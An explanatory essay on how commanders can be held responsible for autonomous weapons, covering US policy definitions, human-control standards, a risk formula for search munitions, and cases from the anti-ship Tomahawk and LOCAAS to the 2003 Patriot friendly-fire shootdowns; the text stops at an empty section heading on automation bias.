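# How commanders can answer for autonomous weapons that act without direct supervision

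## Autonomous weapons and a commander's duties

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it is activated. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft approaching ships and bases. Newer designs use artificial intelligence to recognise targets, and some keep working after the people who launched them lose contact. Governments, military lawyers and campaigners disagree about when a commander may use such a weapon and who should answer if it attacks the wrong target.

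Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he gives an example of air combat where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator fires a missile that nobody can overrule after launch. The missile then switches on its seeker, image-recognition software searches for a target, and the missile steers into whatever the software has identified.

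Before giving that order, the commander should know what else may be flying where the seeker will search. The commander should also know how reliably the software distinguishes an enemy fighter from an airliner, whether testers have tried it against decoys, and what the missile does if it finds no target. If the missile hits an airliner, investigators will ask what the commander knew about air traffic that day, what the tests had shown, whether the launch fell within the missile's approved conditions, and who made each of those decisions.

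### Types of weapon

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and much of the debate borrows from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and much less on how advanced the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

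An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly. Horowitz explains that when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could.

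With a semi-autonomous weapon system, the operator selects the targets, and the weapon should engage only those. "Fire-and-forget" guided missiles are semi-autonomous because a person picks the target and the missile finds its own way to it. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Under the Department of Defense definition, a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group.

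The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the pilot uses it. If the pilot selects a particular flight of enemy aircraft and fires so that those aircraft are probably the only ones in view when the seeker switches on, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the pilot fires it into an area to attack any enemy bomber it finds there, it is autonomous. The user's choice also matters for Anduril's Altius drones. They can carry out a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve or abort each attack. Just Security concludes that the drones are potentially autonomous weapons that users reportedly operate as semi-autonomous ones.

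That makes it hard to tell from the hardware alone what a weapon was doing. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, in Libya's civil war. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and so had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strikes. To settle such a dispute, an investigator would need to know how the user had configured the drone and what orders governed its use.

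The American definitions may also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear from the public record whether a new text is in force.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often use different terms to describe weapons in operation. They say a human is "in the loop" when a semi-autonomous weapon still depends on an operator to choose its targets, "on the loop" when an operator supervises the weapon and can interrupt it, and "out of the loop" when an autonomous weapon runs without supervision and the operator has no further role.

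That description leaves out what people decided before activation. One commander might send a Harpy-like drone over open sea for twenty minutes, after checking that only enemy warships are using radar there. Another might send a similar drone over a city for several hours without checking anything. The human is "out of the loop" in both cases, but only the first commander could say much in defence of the launch.

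The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't reliably indicate how much control a person has, even after activation. A fire-and-forget missile has a human "in the loop" because someone selected its target, but that person may have no way to call it back, whereas the sailor "on the loop" of a Phalanx can still switch it off. Horowitz proposes dropping the loop terms, since they imply constant oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack, and talking instead about the judgment of the people who authorise force.

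US officials have not followed that advice. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz, who helped revise it, says the omission was deliberate.

### How operators lose the ability to supervise

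An enemy can jam the radio link. Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine has shown how easily electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted systems, and American planners expect to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The Department of Defense counts jamming, degraded communications, decoys and coding errors among the causes of weapon "failure". A commander who expects jamming therefore has to treat losing the link as a foreseeable part of the mission.

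Distance weakens supervision as well. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal. Even with a working link, distance limits what a person can know. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) observe in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. The pilot may also have only seconds to decide.

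Speed and numbers also limit supervision, even when communications work. A sailor beside a Phalanx has a good connection to the gun but too little time to intervene for each incoming missile. One operator in charge of many drones faces a similar limit, and Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single person's command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command that would build cheap unmanned systems at scale and begin operating by October 2027. Unless the number of operators grows as fast as the number of systems, each operator will have more to watch.

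Lost contact also removes one of the safeguards in US policy. The Department of Defense wants weapons to break off an engagement or request further operator input if they cannot finish it within the intended time and area. Without a link, a weapon cannot get that input, so the commander depends on it to detect that it has reached a limit and stop.

### Legal duties before and during an attack

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take practical steps to spare civilians, such as choosing another time or weapon.

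People owe these duties. Horowitz and Scharre argue that machines are not moral agents, and that a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon has used it as a tool. US policy likewise requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

When nobody can intervene after launch, the commander must do this legal work beforehand, based on a forecast. The commander in Horowitz's example needs good grounds to expect that the software will distinguish military aircraft from everything else likely to enter the area. Proportionality is harder to assess, because the commander must weigh civilian harm without knowing exactly which target the missile will choose or what will be near it. The available precautions are mostly ones set before launch, such as a smaller search area or a narrower list of targets.

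The difficulty of the forecast depends heavily on the surroundings. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that a "cleaner" battlefield makes it easier to see how an autonomous weapon could work well. Ships and aircraft are the more promising targets. Software that judged whether a person was a combatant would be far harder to justify. Horowitz regards an autonomous tank as one of the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets.

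Commanders can build on the weapons review, the legal check that a state makes before it adopts a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. According to the U.S. Defense Department directive reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), lawyers must examine whether buying or modifying autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is consistent with domestic and international law. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials.

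A favourable review means that the weapon can lawfully serve its intended purpose. It does not establish that a particular launch is lawful, because the reviewers cannot know in advance whether airliners will be in the area. Commanders must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how a force may use its weapons. These may forbid something that the law would allow, such as firing at aircraft that nobody has identified by a second method. US combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field of warfare, must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. A commander who sends a missile tested over the sea to search above a crowded city can no longer rely on those tests.

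### Human judgment and human control

There are two competing standards for how involved people should be in the use of autonomous weapons. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the American standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each attack. The US government chose a flexible word because, as it argued in 2018, no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons already in service allow, and that unguided weapons allow even less.

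Because the word "appropriate" is flexible, a commander cannot learn from it how much knowledge of an area is enough, and an investigator cannot easily use it to show that a commander had too little. A Senate defence bill in 2026 used the same phrase for AI in the planning of attacks, and NOTUS found no detail in the bill about what the judgment would involve. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons.

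The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the campaign group Article 36, which used it in a 2013 report on British policy. By May 2014 it had become a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Many supporters of this standard want a ban and expect that autonomous weapons would fail it. They fear an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and no human is responsible. They also believe a person should make the moral decision to kill, even if a machine could follow the law. Another worry is that a malfunctioning weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it.

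Supporters disagree about how much the phrase should require. Horowitz and Scharre studied existing weapons and arrived at a fairly modest version. Under it, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must also give them effective control. Others hold that the law already requires meaningful human judgment in every individual decision to use lethal force.

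These views differ on the missile fired beyond radio contact. It could meet the modest version if the commander knew enough about the airspace and the software, and "control" in that sense means nearly the same as the American "judgment". It would fail the stricter version, at least against crewed aircraft, because no person decides on the individual target. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an advance decision about an area and a kind of target can count as a decision about each attack that follows. Better testing could make the advance decision safer, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that a human must choose each person to be killed.

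The White House memorandum of June 2026 complicates the American position. It requires AI used for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Read literally, this would exclude a missile that no one can contact in flight, though a looser reading would allow it by counting software corrections that engineers make between missions.

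### Justification and accountability

Any launch raises two questions that need separate answers: did the commander have good enough reasons at the time to expect the weapon to behave acceptably, and who must explain, make amends or face punishment if it behaves badly?

A good answer to one question can leave the other open. A commander may prepare a launch carefully and still see it go wrong, since US policy accepts some risk and aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". A reckless launch may harm nobody and never lead to an inquiry. A force can also name a responsible officer in advance without any evidence that the weapon works. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That statement tells the public whom to ask after a failure, but it doesn't give the officer any reason to trust the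 weapon beforehand.

Just Security describes a case in which aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation. It is unclear whether that approval extends to single tanks that the drones find nearby and supposedly match to the formation, or whether the commander is legally responsible if the drones then attack unlawfully. The order could have addressed this before launch by limiting how far and how long the drones could search and specifying what they should do if the formation broke up.

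## The Tomahawk anti-ship missile and LOCAAS: limits on area and time

A weapon that searches farther or longer has more chances to find the wrong target, so limits on area and time matter. American officers and engineers were working on this problem well before drones could recognise images. The US Navy began deploying an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in 1982 and discarded it after the Cold War without firing it in combat. The US Air Force later spent years developing LOCAAS, a small flying munition meant to hunt for missile launchers, but never fielded it.

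### How the Tomahawk searched for a ship

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet with a warhead. The Navy wanted the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, or TASM, to attack Soviet warships far over the horizon. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a February 1981 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives its range as about 250 nautical miles and its cost as about $4.4 million per missile.

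The launching ship's own sensors could not reach that far, so an attack began with a report from a satellite, a patrol aircraft or a direction-finding station that had located the enemy ship. Computers then estimated where the ship had gone since. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog history that relies largely on the naval historian Norman Friedman, puts the usual delay in getting a report from the sensor to the firing ship at under an hour by the time the missile was in service, down from several hours in the early 1970s.

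The crew planned a flight path that would give the missile a good view of the target and a poor view of any merchant ships whose positions they knew. They fired it along the bearing of the target's estimated position, and nobody could correct its course after launch. It steered by inertial navigation, measuring its own movements without any outside signal. Some distance short of the estimated position, it began to weave from side to side, a pattern that *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* calls a serpentine search. A receiver scanned for radar emissions from enemy ships while the missile's own radar searched for a ship to lock on to. Once it had locked on, the missile attacked.

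The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the missile might encounter a different one first. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, therefore counts TASM as an autonomous weapon in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He calls it a "bounded search" weapon because it searched for targets within a prescribed area.

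That area grew after observers lost contact with a warship, because the ship could sail in any direction from its last known position. Naval planners call the circle it could have reached the area of uncertainty (Center for International Maritime Security [CIMSEC], 2024). A Tomahawk flies at about 500 knots, so it needed half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time, a ship making 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles, in addition to any distance it had covered before launch. Searching also used fuel, which cut the missile's useful range from 450 nautical miles in a straight line to about 250, according to Naval Gazing.

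### Why officers distrusted the missile

The American and Soviet fleets never fought, so the missile's lack of combat use is weak evidence of reluctance to use it. What auditors and officers wrote at the time is better evidence, and most of them raised the difficulty of knowing which ships the missile would find.

GAO reported that the Navy's own evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon "seriously limited". Ship identification was especially weak. GAO also criticised the tests because they lacked specific criteria for success, took place in a structured environment and depended heavily on the scenario. Because of these flaws, even a good result could not have given a captain much reassurance.

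Three years after the missile entered service, a retired commander named Cuccias asked in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) whether the Navy had bought a weapon "that we cannot use at sea". Cuccias wanted to know whether friendly or neutral ships were close to the target, and thought little of the answer that other shipping "shouldn't be there". Cuccias recalled that in 1941 British warships fighting the *Bismarck* trained their guns on a US Coast Guard cutter that had strayed within six miles of the battle, and identified it only at the last moment. A missile fired from hundreds of miles away allowed no such late identification, so Cuccias proposed sending a remotely piloted aircraft to find the target and inspect it visually before launch. Cuccias conceded that this would fail in very bad weather or with 100 ships in the search area.

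*C2T of the Antiship Tomahawk Missile*, an article in The Submarine Review signed W.J.R., argues that submarine captains should generally not make the decision to attack. A target 200 miles away might not be clearly identified, so the missile might hit the wrong ship, and the article says a headquarters ashore would have better information. It also objects to the missile's search for its target, because a missile flying around with its radar on warns the enemy and is easier to shoot down.

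Yet the same article suggests that a submarine could fire with very little information. In its example, a captain knows an enemy cruiser's bearing but not its distance, and launches with the missile's radar on for the whole flight. The missile has a good chance of hitting the cruiser at 60, 120 or even 180 miles. It would also examine any other ship along that track, and would stop searching once it accepted one as a target.

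Naval Gazing gives figures from a 1980s simulation. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The remaining 61 hit none of these. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the original target. These figures are second-hand and come without the scenario behind them, so they are weak evidence of the missile's general error rate. Hitting another Soviet warship perhaps wasted a missile on a lesser target, but in a war that ship would still have been a military target. A commander would have had to answer for the eight hits on neutral ships.

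The missile's radar-detecting receiver was supposed to prevent such mistakes, since merchant ships do not carry warship radars. It helped only if the target's radar was on, and according to some reports, engineers had set it to recognise a radar carried by only two Soviet ships.

Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, a Naval War College study, also describes admirals from the aircraft carrier community who opposed the missile because it threatened their aircraft's mission. Their opposition could have biased the Navy's judgment of a weapon that let a destroyer do a carrier's job. But it does not explain the auditors' findings, and a 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short service to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away, especially since a fast ship could move far during the missile's flight.

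### Calculating the risk of a wrong attack

A short formula shows how quickly the danger grows:

risk of a wrong attack = 1 − exp(−density × area × error rate)

Density is the average number of other ships per square nautical mile, area is the amount of sea the missile searches, and the error rate is the chance that its seeker wrongly accepts a ship it examines. Density times area gives the expected number of other ships the missile will meet, and multiplying that by the error rate gives the expected number of wrong acceptances, n. If the ships are scattered at random and the seeker's errors are independent, the chance of no wrong acceptance is e^(−n), where e is about 2.718, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n).

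David Jacques of the Air Force Institute of Technology derived the expression for munitions that search on their own and published it in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002). Naval analysts had used the same model of randomly scattered ships earlier. Becker (1986) applied it to the escorts around a valuable target in a thesis on anti-ship missiles.

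In this invented example, a warship can travel at 30 knots in any direction. There is one other ship per 500 square nautical miles, and the seeker wrongly accepts 5% of the ships it examines.

| Time since the last report | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Other ships expected | Risk if the missile examines every ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | 1.4 | 7% |
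| 60 minutes | 30 | 2,827 | 5.7 | 25% |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 6,362 | 12.7 | 47% |

Doubling the time doubles the radius and so quadruples the area. The risk grows slightly less than fourfold, because a missile can make only one wrong attack. The last row is close to the real weapon's situation at full range, when the report is an hour old at launch and the flight takes half an hour.

The table assumes that the missile meets every ship in the circle, but it may find the intended ship first and stop searching. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives an equation for a search that ends at the first attack, whether on the right target or the wrong one. If the intended ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle and the seeker always recognises it, the risks at 30 and 60 minutes fall to about 3.5% and 13%. These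 are roughly half the table's figures because, on average, the missile reaches its target halfway through the search. If the intended ship has left the area or was never there, the table's figures apply.

Assuming that ships are scattered at random can also understate the risk, because merchant ships bunch together in shipping lanes and an average for the whole ocean is too low for a search that crosses one. The first report of the target's position may be wrong too, so Cuccias added the error in that position to the distance the target could have sailed. In the invented example, an error of five nautical miles raises the 30-minute risk from 7% to about 12%.

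A commander can also work backwards from the highest acceptable risk to find the limits on area and time. For a risk limit of 5%, the missile in the example may search at most about 513 square nautical miles, so it must finish within 26 minutes of the last report. Better software that halved the seeker's error rate would extend this to only 36 minutes, because the search area grows with the square of the delay.

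This matters for newer missiles that can share a search, which CIMSEC expects will let fleets fire with less information. If the missiles then search four times the area, the error rate in the example has to fall from 5% to 1.25% to keep the risk the same.

### LOCAAS and the search for missile launchers

The Air Force had a similar problem on land. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles and drove the launchers away before aircraft could find them. One response was the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a miniature jet that carried its own warhead and was cheap enough to use once.

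After release from an aircraft, LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles to an area that planners had chosen beforehand, navigating by satellite. There it followed a programmed pattern at a height of about 750 feet, according to the reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*. Its seeker was a laser radar, which measures the shape of an object by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software compared that shape with a library of approved targets. The munition attacked if it found a match and otherwise kept searching for up to half an hour, until its fuel ran out.

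CNAS gives the LOCAAS search area as 62 square miles, or more if the target was nearby and the munition arrived with fuel to spare. A briefing in *Critical Targets*, from the Federation of American Scientists archive, advertised up to 100 square nautical miles, but that figure was for a dispenser holding four LOCAAS munitions.

Many more objects can fool a seeker on land than at sea. In one of Jacques's calculations, one munition searches 50 square kilometres for one target. Its chance of success starts to fall rapidly once the seeker would mistake something else for the target more than about once per 100 square kilometres. At that rate, a munition that searched the full 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) without meeting its real target would have roughly an 80% chance of attacking something else. The rate is Jacques's illustration, not a measurement of LOCAAS, but it gives an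 idea of how accurate the seeker had to be.

According to Work, the weapon never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have added cost and created a signal the enemy could attack.

Work also cites the Pentagon's rule on breaking off unfinished engagements, but Directive 3000.09, which contains it, first appeared in 2012. The rule can't have stopped LOCAAS during its development, though it may well have grown out of the same worry. Work's paper argues that the American military has been careful with autonomous weapons, and LOCAAS is the paper's best example of restraint, which is a reason to look at other accounts.

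In 1997 the Air Force proposed LOCAAS for a demonstration programme, but officials removed it from the final list that May. The briefing in FAS's *Powered LOCAAS ACTD*, the earliest of these accounts, lists three objections: the laser radar and target recognition seemed immature, the concept needed more work, and the Army would not contribute money. It does not mention civilians or friendly troops. But immature target recognition makes wrong attacks likely, so the technical objection overlaps with the one that Work reports.

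The programme survived this setback. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that in January 1998 the Air Force planned to merge it with a small bomb project in a joint programme starting in fiscal year 2003. Late in 1998 Lockheed Martin won a contract to develop LOCAAS further. LOCAAS later became the Air Force's top priority for new armaments, but Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". Lockheed Martin later built that version. In a test over Florida in October 2005, an operator redirected the munition in flight through a data link, according to the company's announcement in Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005).

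This later history supports Work's main point. A contractor does not normally add an operator and a radio to a cheap autonomous munition unless the customer is uneasy about the autonomy. Kish and colleagues, writing at the Air Force's own institute in the same year, described limits on false attacks as "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter". Money probably mattered too, both in 1997 and when the data link raised the price. The record does not show that leaders rejected a finished, reliable weapon purely on principle.

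### SADARM and the smaller search area

In Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired a munition that chose its own targets. SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) was an artillery shell that released two submunitions over enemy vehicles. Each came down under a parachute, scanned the ground beneath it with radar and infrared sensors, and fired a metal slug at an armoured vehicle if it detected one. Without an engine, it could not search elsewhere, and its search ended within moments.

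The Air Force used a similar weapon, the CBU-105, in the same invasion. It was a guided dispenser that released 40 small sensor-equipped warheads over a group of vehicles. According to CNAS, it worked best against targets within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS could search more than 2,000 times as much ground. At the same rate of one wrong acceptance per 100 square kilometres, a single sensor covering the CBU-105's whole area would have less than a 0.1% chance of a wrong attack, compared with about 80% for LOCAAS.

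The weapons that were approved, SADARM and the CBU-105, did not necessarily have better sensors than the ones that were rejected. Their users had already done most of the searching. The Pentagon treats the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles and the warheads only divide it up. But the attack then depends on that selection. If the tanks have driven off and buses have taken their place, a small search area puts the weapon directly above the buses.

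### What a commander can set

The commander has more control over area than over any other term in the formula. He or she can set the boundary of the search in an order, and can also shrink the area indirectly by requiring a fresh report of the target's position or by firing from closer range. Delay before the search enlarges the area because the target has time to move. A long search of a fixed area also gives new traffic time to enter, which the simple formula leaves out.

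A long search is less of a problem where there is nothing else to hit. The density in the formula was close to zero for the Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, which was designed to be anchored in the deep sea and release a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because civilians have no reason to be at that depth, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were.

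Commanders usually cannot change the density of traffic, but they can find out how dense it is and choose a place and time with less of it. Kish and colleagues would estimate the density from intelligence about the enemy's forces. That intelligence may cover decoys and other military vehicles, but it is less likely to include farm lorries, which could fool the same seeker.

The type of target affects both the density and the error rate, because it determines which other objects look similar. Jacques compares a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with a search for a command van near a highway intersection. Far more things resemble a van, and far more of them are on the road. A manufacturer therefore can't supply a single error rate that holds everywhere, so testers have to estimate the rate for particular targets and surroundings.

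The seeker's quality limits what it can distinguish, but someone still has to decide how strict it should be. A stricter setting causes fewer wrong attacks but misses more real targets. Kish and colleagues work through a case with one real target and, on average, 25 objects that might be mistaken for it. With the setting that gives the best chance of hitting the target, the munition hits it 54% of the time and attacks something else 32% of the time. If the planner allows no more than a 20% chance of a wrong attack, the chance of hitting the target falls only to 48%. A commander might gladly accept that trade, but has to know that the setting exists to make it.

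In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux would have units work through a checklist of restrictions before each launch. This is a fair description of control over area and time. It is a weaker description of control over the error rate, which a commander has to take from somebody else's tests, and over the strictness setting, which may be deep in the software.

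That setting can also change during a flight. Kish and colleagues calculated the best way to vary it and found that a munition with no cap on wrong attacks should become steadily less strict as its search runs out, because there is no benefit in preserving an expendable weapon. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. In their example, varying the setting improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over a constant one. For that small gain, the commander would have a weapon most likely to accept a doubtful target in the last minutes of its search.

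## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: failure under human supervision

A person supervising a weapon can guard against its seeker's mistakes by stopping it before it attacks the wrong target. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system could do this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but within eleven days Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

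A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

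Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with official guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

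In 2003 Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged it a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain.

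As the pilot began to descend from about 18,000 feet, a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their missile instantly killed the pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

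*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a much shorter time, less than 10 seconds. Hawley's team had read the military inquiries, but the figure appears in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The British board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably better. The difference matters because a minute is long enough to ask another unit what it can see, if the connection to it is good.

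About two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover. The F-16's pilot fired at the battery and damaged its radar, but nobody was hurt.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

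Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion headquarters. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command, which ran the war, as finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

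The tactical director at headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, White's father told reporters that his son radioed that he could see two missiles and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds.

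Investigators disagree about what the crews saw. Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley believes that radar interference created a track for a missile that did not exist. On this account, the Patriot interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article about software in military accidents, describes how such "ghost tracks" could arise when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because the same interference could have caused both reports. The question may never be settled, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders had been working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report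 by a television journalist who had travelled with the battalion.

### How the causes combined

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. It was more confident about the effect of some than others, as this selection shows.

| Cause | What went wrong | The board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them | The criteria should have been much tighter and based on Iraq's weapons |
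| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about | An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement |
| Network links | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Crew training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
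| Rules of engagement | The battery could fire in self-defence without higher approval | The rules did too little to protect a wrongly classified friendly aircraft |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

The Tornado was shot down only because several of these failures coincided. A working transponder would have saved it despite the broad classification rules. Even without one, tighter rules or a more patient Patriot crew could have saved it.

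But the failures were connected. The missing communications equipment deprived the crew of a full picture of the airspace. It may also have kept them from receiving the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Multiplying several small probabilities together beforehand would therefore have underestimated the danger. The codes might not have helped, though, because the board thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder, which could have stopped both signals.

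The F/A-18 shootdown had a different mix of causes. The batteries and their headquarters could communicate, which made matters worse because each report made the others seem more credible. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to launch status, though its public summary gave no details. The standby rule, which commanders had introduced as a safeguard, created a new way to fire by mistake. It would have worked better if they had also taken the batteries out of automatic mode.

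Both accidents happened in very crowded airspace. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, although they amounted to only about one in every 20,000 flights. Even if the chance of a wrong shootdown per flight had been ten times lower, the chance that Patriot would have shot down at least one friendly aircraft in a war of that size would still have been nearly one in five.

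### Automation bias and the limits of a veto

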